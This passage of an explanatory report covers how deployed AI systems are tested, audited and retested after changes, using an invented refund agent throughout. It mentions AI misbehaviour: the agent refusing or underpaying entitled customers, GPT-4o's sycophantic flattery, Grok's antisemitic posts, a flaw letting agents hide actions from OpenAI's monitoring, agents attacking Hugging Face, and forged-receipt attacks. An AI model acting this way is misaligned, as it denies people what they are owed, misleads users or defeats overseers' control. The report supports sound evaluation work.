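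None of the four was designed for a report on one shop's agent, with its own refund policy and payment cap. An older proposal, the 2019 FactSheets, comes closer because it describes a service, including how customers use it and how the supplier monitors it. Dhar and colleagues consider it a poor fit for general-purpose models for the same reason.

NIST has more recently given more attention to systems. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 200-2, a four-stage method organisations can use to design their own assessments of AI systems. The shop could use that method to plan its test and follow the reporting practices in AI 800-2.

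### The Evaluation Cards audit

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied their software to about 102,000 public results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They reported that at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of cases, and that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Neither figure is a percentage of the 102,000 results.

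For the first figure, they grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, which gave 50,461 combinations. They then checked whether the record for each included the temperature and maximum output length and, for tests of agents, the evaluation plan and the limits that applied. At least one required item was missing for 48,698 combinations. The maximum length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%, and every combination involving an agent benchmark lacked both the plan and the limits.

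These settings can change a score considerably. If a tester cuts off a model's answer before the conclusion, the grader may mark it wrong, and another tester who allows longer answers will get a better score from the same model.

For 180 pairs with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

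The 96.5% describes what the database records, not how well the tests were run. A careful tester may have forgotten to publish the temperature, and some settings may appear in a developer's original document but not in the database, which relies partly on copying from leaderboards. Even a record with both settings doesn't guarantee that someone can repeat the test, since Reuel and colleagues did not require details such as the hardware.

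For the second figure, they counted 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark and found more than one reporting party for only 1.8%. The single party behind the other 98.2% was often an outsider rather than the developer. For GPT-5, outsiders supplied 186 of 213 results. Developers were the only ones to report results for 15.1% of the agent benchmarks and 0.8% of the safety benchmarks. The 98.2% is therefore little indication of how often developers are the only source of results for their own models.

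The figure may also be somewhat too high. The software has to match the different names that two organisations may use for the same benchmark, and it identified benchmarks correctly in only 77.4% of a sample of 200. If it counts one benchmark as two, each may appear to have a single source.

When several organisations scored the same model on the same metric, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, for example, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The threshold makes no allowance for chance, which may explain some of the smaller differences. The largest differences can also be misleading. One organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and another reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes and they may have tested different ones.

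The audit's finding on documentation also needs caution. For the median benchmark, the database had 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues looked for, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the collection they used. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for documentation and the rest scored 11%. The low median probably reflects missing descriptions in the collection at least as much as poor documentation by the benchmarks' makers.

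Reuel and colleagues say their database is incomplete and over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. They also warn developers against presenting a complete record as proof of a good test. Even so, the audit is strong evidence that public scores are usually reported without their settings.

### Safety results for agents

The audit mainly concerns models, while the AI Agent Index covers finished products. Staufer, Feng and colleagues published its 2025 edition in February 2026 and described 30 prominent agents as they were at the end of 2025. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself.

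Some of the other developers may have tested their agents, but a buyer can't use results that weren't published. Many of the agents run on models that have detailed cards, but those cards describe only the model.

### Objections to full disclosure

A detailed report can help attackers. If the shop publishes the wording of a forged receipt that fooled its agent, other people will copy it. The shop can avoid this by publishing the general technique and the number of forgeries that worked, and putting the exact text in a confidential annex for its payment company and auditor. Once it has fixed the fault, it can usually release the text.

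A shop can also use confidentiality as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. Readers can't check the withheld information, but the public part of the report can at least state what kind of information it is, why the shop withheld it, and who outside the shop has read it. The failure rate should stay public, because a payment company needs to know that 5 of 40 forgeries worked, and a fraudster gains little from knowing it.

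A full report would also give away the test cases. DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, shows how much a tester can disclose without publishing the questions. Scale AI, which keeps the data private, made it with CAISSI, the new name of the NIST centre CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts assembled the questions, that reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them, and that the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% of the questions correctly.

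The shop could publish five of its 200 forbidden requests, chosen at random, so that outsiders can judge the quality of its own hidden cases. It could then replace those five before the next test. An auditor could read the other 195.

Small firms may also find a long report too expensive. Dhar and colleagues accept this concern and want reports to be easy to write, with templates and completed examples. They also don't want to require tests that need a lot of computing power. Reuel and colleagues consider a partly complete card useful, and point out that people have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand.

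Automatic collection won't help the shop much, because nobody else has published results for its agent. But the shop should already have most of what it needs for the report. The configuration list exists, the test software can log the settings and the runs, and the pass marks are in a dated file. Checking the grader against people takes work, but the shop needs to do that to trust its own result, even if it publishes nothing. A small firm can reasonably save money by testing fewer claims and writing a two-page report, but it saves nothing by leaving out the number of runs.

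All three problems become easier if the shop prepares different versions for different readers. Customers could get a paragraph, business partners the full report, and an auditor the annex as well. Reuel and colleagues do something similar with a summary view and a research view. If the temperature is missing, a researcher sees that, while a policymaker reads that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. Both views come from the same record, and the shop should do the same so that its short version can't contradict its long one.

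### The refund agent's result in two forms

The result might take one line in a model card or system card. The figures here and in the short report are invented.

> Refund policy test, March: 97%

The number is accurate, because the agent did not pay 194 of the 200 forbidden requests. But a manager who saw only this line would probably approve the launch. The short report leads to a different decision:

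> We tested whether the refund agent follows the refund policy of 1 March when it serves logged-in customers who write in English on the website. We did not test the phone app or the Christmas season. We ran the configuration of 3 March, attached in full, from 4 to 8 March. Both safeguards were on, and we used stand-ins for the order system and the payment service. We checked that the tools worked but did not change the agent's instructions to improve its results. We based the ordinary conversations on a random sample of February chats. Our returns clerk wrote the other cases, and the people who write the agent's instructions did not see them. We ran each case once. We set the pass marks on 24 February.

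| Cases | Runs | Result | 95% interval | Pass mark | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 200 | 1 improper refund (0.5%) | 0.01–2.8% | At most 1% of all conversations | Not established |
| Permitted requests | 200 | 170 paid correctly (85%) | 79–90% | At least 95% | No |
| Forbidden requests | 200 | 6 paid (3%) | 1.1–6.4% | No more than staff, who paid 9 | Yes, but the difference could be chance |
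| Forged receipts, false approvals and repeated attempts | 40 | 5 paid (12.5%) | 4–27% | No more than the previous version, which paid 7 | Yes, but the difference could be chance |
| Payment service fails or answers late | 50 | No failures | Up to 5.8% | Never | No failure seen |
| Requests for another customer's data or money | 50 | No failures | Up to 5.8% | Never | No failure seen |
| Refunds above $80 | 50 | None paid without approval | Up to 5.8% | Never | No failure seen |

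> The intervals are two-sided, except in the last three rows, which give one-sided upper limits. Since about 4% of our customers ask for a forbidden refund, we estimate that 0.6% of all conversations would end in an improper refund. We ran too few conversations to show that the true rate is below 1%. A program compared each payment with the policy, and a language model checked whether replies misled the customer. We compared the model with two clerks on 200 replies. It missed 1 of the 10 misleading replies and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 190. The clerks then read every reply the model flagged in the full test and a random sample of the rest, and found 4 misleading replies. All six forbidden refunds were below $80, so no employee saw them. Four were for worn coats. In one, the customer wrote that she had worn the coat "only to a wedding", and the agent accepted it as unworn and paid $75.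 When we repeated the permitted requests with the safeguards off, the agent paid 188 correctly, so the safeguards probably caused about 18 of the 30 failures. We excluded four runs because the stand-in payment service crashed before the agent replied, and ran those cases again. Our payment company has read the technical annex, which contains the forged receipts. Two of the shop's engineers ran the test and the shop paid for it. Nobody outside the shop has checked the results. On 10 March the operations manager postponed the launch because the agent had refused or underpaid too many customers who were entitled to a refund.

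## Who should run the test, and with what access?

Two of the shop's engineers tested the refund agent. They had the full configuration, the logs and a sample of February's chats, but they worked for a manager who wanted to launch. An outside tester would have less reason to overlook the agent's faults, but one who could use only the chat window wouldn't know which version had answered or whether a clerk had stopped a payment.

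A company can solve part of this problem by letting an outsider see its records. But the company then usually chooses the tester and decides what they may see and publish, and a tester it pays may hope for more work.

### What each kind of access lets a tester establish

The table shows what an outsider could learn about the invented refund agent.

| Access | What the tester could establish | What would remain unknown |
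|---|---|---|
| Chat window on the website | The agent paid, refused or misled the tester on these attempts | The version, and the reason for a refusal |
| Configuration record and a private copy | How often a known configuration fails on chosen cases | How often customers bring such cases |
| Logs of real conversations | How often recorded failures happened in service | Failures that nobody recorded |
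| A copy with safeguards off | What the model attempts when nothing stops it | How the product behaves, unless the tester also runs it with safeguards on |
| The model's reasoning, training data and saved versions from training | Signs that it noticed the test, or that training rewarded the fault | How often the fault reaches customers |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the shop knew of a fault and what it did about it | Whether the agent works |

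A tester with the access listed at the bottom of the table may still lack the kind listed at the top. For example, an auditor could read all the shop's memos without ever testing how the agent handles a refund request. The shop also can't give its auditor the model's training data, because the shop is an outsider to the company that made the model.

Knowing how a product works can make attacks on it more effective. The US government experts who tested ChatGPT Agent had early access to its design, and their finished attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. No second team tried to attack the product without early access, so it isn't clear how much the access helped.

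Documents can reveal faults that nobody could discover by talking to a chatbot. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems doing research and development. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey about model use that had a small sample and poorly framed questions. But METR was judging the report's argument, so its review doesn't measure how the model behaves.

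Testers may have to give up some freedom to publish to get deeper access. In a pilot in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the software that monitors its internal agents. They could read internal code and talk to some technical staff. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

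### Government testers in the US and the UK

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and testers can work in classified settings.

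These agreements mainly concern what models could do in areas that affect national security. CAISI moved closer to testing deployed systems in March 2026, when it agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) evaluate AI tools. The GSA buys technology for federal agencies, and its plan with CAISI includes "hands-on testing within real federal workflows", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The agencies did not tell FedScoop whether they would publish the results.

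In June, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while officials carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed sources. The centre continued to test models internally. The halt was not total at first, since in July NIST's website carried UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a Chinese model. In a letter, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quoted the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the evaluation, and asked the Commerce Department why officials had blocked other reports.

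By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent director, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political influence over the findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Some of its work still reaches the public through partners, as with the DualChem questions.

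The executive order set up a separate, voluntary process in which the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies measure models' hacking ability against a classified benchmark. Developers who take part may give the government a model up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. In August a White House official announced that the testing framework was complete, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The results could help the government protect its networks, but a business choosing a model can't consult a classified score.

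Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supports the security work but wants CAISI to publish where possible. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he points out that CAISI's earlier reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid models with serious security weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has continued to publish, and in July 2026 it reported on the hacking ability of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download such models, so a tester doesn't need the developer's permission. For closed models like GPT-6 Astra, the institute depends on the developer's cooperation, especially if it wants to test with the safeguards off.

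### The pledge to embed outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that covers internal evaluations, independent external audits and board oversight, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The accord is voluntary, and the AP reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance.

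Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had also given METR access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

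Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Publication rights therefore increase with access, whereas in OpenAI's summer pilot the researchers saw internal code but could publish only a summary.

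OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run.
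- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

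thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, since the assessors have limited choice of whom to talk to and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the research teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI concedes part of the point itself. A footnote in its announcement acknowledges that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI calls this a first phase and argues that deep access has to be balanced against security and confidentiality.

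### Models, products and procedures

Most of these arrangements would tell the shop little about its refund agent, because they examine models or the companies that make them.

| Arrangement | What outsiders test or review | Does it test a deployed system? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's agreements with developers | National security risks of models, before and after release | Occasionally, as with ChatGPT Agent |
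| Federal hacking framework | Models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | No |
| CAISSI and the General Services Administration | AI tools in federal work | Yes, if the hands-on tests go ahead as planned |
| UK AISI's published tests | Mainly the abilities of models | Usually not |
| White House accord | Companies' safety controls | It does not clearly require this; a review of procedures may be enough |
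| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Mainly a review of the company, with access to its internal systems |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Training, internal use and OpenAI's own tests | They focus on models in training and internal use |

Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028, and California lawmakers have proposed a register of AI auditors. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework is reviewing procedures, and may never run the product. A register can help a company find an auditor, but a listing is good evidence of competence only if someone examined the auditor first.

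### Who pays the tester

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers to keep giving it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. Anthropic and Accenture already have a commercial partnership. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

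Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include having no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. Accenture is large enough that one contract may not make it dependent, but readers of its findings have good reason to ask how much other work it does for Anthropic.

In September 2026, Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a federal body to stand between developers and auditors. It would work roughly like this:

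1. The clearinghouse accredits auditors who meet minimum standards.
2. Developers who opt in pay fees that finance the system.
3. The clearinghouse, rather than the developer, assigns an auditor to each audit.

The third step should weaken the auditor's incentive to please the developer, since the developer couldn't switch to a more lenient auditor the next year. But paying the fees is voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide might stay out. Accreditation also requires agreement on what a competent test looks like, and evaluators still disagree about much of that.

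### Should outside testing be compulsory?

The Federation argues for independent testing by pointing to other industries. Buyers don't rely on carmakers' own crash tests, drug companies can't certify their own drugs, and outside accountants audit public companies. People who never chose an AI system may also suffer if it fails, and they have no way to demand the evidence themselves.

Under a voluntary system, the developer can narrow the questions or end the arrangement. Its staff may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A legal right for evaluators to interview staff privately would make such disputes less damaging to a test.

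Voluntary testing of ChatGPT Agent found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed, and the company presents its work with the US and UK institutes as proof that cooperation improves security. NIST describes its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements". Developers may also share more when they expect useful advice than when they fear a fine. But these successes don't show how many faults remain in products whose makers refused access.

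Compulsory tests would also cause delays. White House advisers including the investor David Sacks have warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever runs it. Delay is harmful when a new version fixes a dangerous fault in the old one. A short deadline for testers would limit the delay but give them less time to find problems.

Giving outside testers access also creates security risks. A model without safeguards is useful to testers and criminals for the same reason, so every outside copy needs protection. Companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Testers can reduce both risks by working on the developer's own computers, as METR and Redwood did, but then the developer controls the equipment they depend on.

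There may also be too few qualified people. The three outside researchers who investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubts that six people can audit a company of Anthropic's size. If governments required outside tests before training more testers, many of the certificates might be based on very shallow testing.

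The Federation of American Scientists' second proposal, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The Federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the hacking standard and decides which models meet it. The centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, though the Federation accepts that using them would take extra time and resources. They do depend on the government, so they would be a better check on developers than on the agencies that fund them.

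Compulsory outside testing seems easiest to justify where a failure could seriously harm people who had no say in the decision. It is harder to justify for every customer-service agent. At the estimated failure rate of 0.6%, the shop would lose about $6,000 a month to improper refunds. If a full outside test cost $30,000 (an invented price), it would have to prevent five months of these losses to pay for itself. But this calculation leaves out harm to customers, such as one whose address the agent gives to a former partner. The shop would bear little of that harm, so a rule could reasonably require an outside test of the agent's access to personal data and leave the refund tests to the shop.

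### An outside check that the shop could afford

The shop could keep its engineers as the main testers and pay an outsider to check their work. Suppose the engineers wrongly passed 10 of the 200 runs with forbidden requests. If the auditor draws 60 of the runs at random and grades them again, the chance of missing all ten errors is

140/200 × 139/199 × … × 131/191 ≈ 2.6%

The auditor therefore has about a 97% chance of drawing at least one of the errors while reading less than a third of the runs. This works only if the log is complete. The test software should send each run to the auditor as it finishes, so that the engineers can't quietly delete one.

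Grading old runs again won't test a kind of request the engineers never tried, so the auditor should also write perhaps 40 new cases and run them on the private copy, with access to the configuration record. The contract should fix the fee in advance and let the auditor publish, without the shop's approval, everything except customers' details and the text of working forgeries.

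## When does a change to the system call for a new test?

The shop's March result applies only to the agent as configured on 3 March. If the shop switches to a newer model in May, rewrites the instructions in June and lets the agent cancel orders in July, nobody will have tested the agent that customers are then using, but a register entry with the shop's name and the purpose "customer service" will still be accurate.

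Repeating every test after every edit would cost too much, so the shop needs a rule for which changes call for which tests. Two failures in 2025 show that a seemingly small update can alter a lot.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model's responses too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

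OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before launch:

- Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide.
- Experts talked to the model at length. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.

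None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while. The experts were uneasy but the numbers were good, and the company decided to launch.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it used the same kind of rating to judge A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the test. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. If so, testing each change separately would not have been enough.

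The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was the testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The new rule may also block some harmless updates, because testers presumably have vague misgivings about those too, though OpenAI didn't report how often.

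### The old instructions in Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the language model had not changed. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to software upstream of the bot had added outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

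xAI experimented with the instructions to find which lines were responsible, and blamed three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". In a thread full of extremist posts, reflecting the tone meant writing another one.

xAI said that it normally tests Grok as a whole before release, including the system prompt and tools. It did not explain why those tests failed to stop this update. A test of the bare model would have given the same result on 7 and 8 July.

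xAI gave a few lines of text as the cause, but that explanation may also be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had publicly changed Grok's instructions so that it would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI did not name that change as a cause, and outsiders can't repeat its experiments on the live software.

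After deleting the old instructions, xAI ran simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's problematic responses. The company could keep these simulations as permanent test cases for later updates.

### Sorting the changes

The table gives a workable rule for the refund agent.

| Change | Invented example | What to run before release |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer's next release | Every test, because any behaviour may differ |
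| New tool or permission | The agent can cancel orders | New cases for the new action, attacks that try to exploit it, and the old cases |
| New system prompt | "Keep replies short" | All the old cases, including those that seem unrelated |
| New retrieval data | The return period falls from 30 days to 14 | Cases whose correct answer depends on the changed document, and a check that the old copy is gone |
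| New user group | Customers who write in Spanish | A fresh sample from that group |
| Unannounced change by the model's supplier | Different answers under the same version name | A small fixed set every day, and every test if the results shift |

A new user group is easy to miss because nobody edits the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs and starts using it for every vacancy. The software is the same, but the maker's test on applicants for shop assistant jobs gives little information about how the tool ranks accountants.

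The shop can't schedule a test for a supplier's update that it doesn't know about. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a strategy paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls continuous retesting of prompts the only reliable defence against silent degradation. That seems a little strong, since a shop can also ask its supplier for a dated version of the model. But the supplier can still change how it runs that version.

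In August 2025, for example, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made answers from its Claude models worse. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). If the shop's agent had used that model and the shop had sent 50 test requests a day, the chance of even one reaching a wrong server would at first have been

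1 − 0.992<sup>50</sup> ≈ 33%

At 16% it would have been almost certain. These figures assume that each request was routed independently, but at Anthropic follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. A misrouted request could also still get a good answer. Anthropic's own benchmarks did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints helped the company's engineers find the causes. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

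### Regression sets and staged release

A regression set is a fixed collection of cases that testers rerun after each change to see whether anything has got worse. Because the cases stay the same, testers can compare the old and new versions case by case, which is more sensitive than comparing averages.

Suppose version 14 of the shop's instructions handles 170 of 200 permitted refund requests correctly and version 15 handles 162. If the shop had used different requests for each version, a drop of four percentage points could easily be luck. With the same requests, it can see that 10 cases went from pass to fail and 2 from fail to pass. If the new instructions made no difference, each of those 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that at least 10 would be for the worse is

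(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 1.9%

The shop therefore has fairly good evidence that version 15 is worse, and the returns clerk can read the 10 new failures to find out why.

A regression set detects only the faults that its cases trigger. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding agent, Claude Code, to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

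A second fault affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software then deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The refund agent could have a similar fault that appears only when a customer goes to lunch mid-conversation, and the shop wouldn't find it if all its test customers reply within seconds. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt. It also wants more of its employees to use the exact version the public gets.

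In a staged release, the company gives a new version to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage, but a small group may not contain enough of the cases that matter. If the shop gives version 15 to 1% of its customers for a month, the new version will handle 200 of the shop's 20,000 conversations, and only about 8 of those customers will ask for a forbidden refund. Even if version 15 paid 12% of such requests instead of 3%, the shop should expect only about one improper payment that month. The shop also has to choose the right measure, since satisfaction scores could rise as the agent pays more undeserved refunds.

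### "Substantial modification" and change control plans

As passed in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to go through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if its current user keeps using it, according to the European Commission. Schnurr explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that affects compliance.

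Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. For example, the retailer might retrain its hiring tool on the past year's applicants, or lower the score that gets someone onto the shortlist. The vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one, which could greatly affect the tool's accuracy. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. Schnurr argues that whether an update calls for a new test depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to define that assessment broadly. His paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of the changes that require a new test, though its publisher says the views are his own.

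Schnurr points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer doing a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification doesn't affect. For an AI system, though, it may take a test to find out which aspects a new instruction affects.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices settle more of this in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker asks the agency to approve a range of future changes at the same time as the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. A plan has three parts: the intended changes, the methods and pass marks for testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks.

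An invented example is software that detects signs of stroke on brain scans. The plan might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a locked set of 1,000 scans. Under the plan, the maker could release a retrained version that finds 93% without another application, but not one that finds 90%. A version that also looks for tumours would fall outside the plan because it would have a new purpose.

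The EU has a partial equivalent of the FDA's plans for future changes. If a high-risk system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. FDA staff review a plan before the maker can use it, but most providers of systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III assess their own systems, so often no outsider will have judged whether the planned changes and tests were sensible.

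Approved plans work best for narrow products with a measurable task. A plan for GPT-4o would have had to list the tests in advance, and if nobody had thought to include one for sycophancy, the April update could have passed.

Both approaches also assess one product at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. An update covered by a change control plan could make the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also shift its scores. The alarm system may then perform worse, even though it hasn't changed. The hospital would need to test the two together, regardless of what the law requires for either one.

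### Checking the forecast after release

Once a system is in service, the company can compare the system's actual failure rate with the rate it predicted, as OpenAI did with its replayed conversations. Suppose the shop fixes the underpayments that delayed the agent's launch, tests again, and forecasts that 0.6% of conversations will end in an improper refund. It starts using the agent in June. The clerk then audits 1,000 random conversations and finds 15 improper refunds instead of the expected 6. If the forecast were right, she would find 15 or more only about 0.1% of the time.

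The forecast could be wrong for two different reasons. If 40% of customers now ask for forbidden refunds instead of 4%, perhaps because a trick has spread online, the shop should expect

0.40 × 3% + 0.60 × 0.5% = 1.5%

which is exactly what the clerk found, and the agent is no worse than it was in the test. If the share is still 4%, the agent fails more often with real customers than with test customers, and the shop needs better test cases.

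The position paper *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues for treating monitoring as a statistical problem, because the correct answer may arrive late or never. It also warns that people can look at the same data and disagree about whether a system has failed. For example, ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was unfair because its false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by a different standard, because its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. The shop should therefore define an improper refund before it starts counting them.

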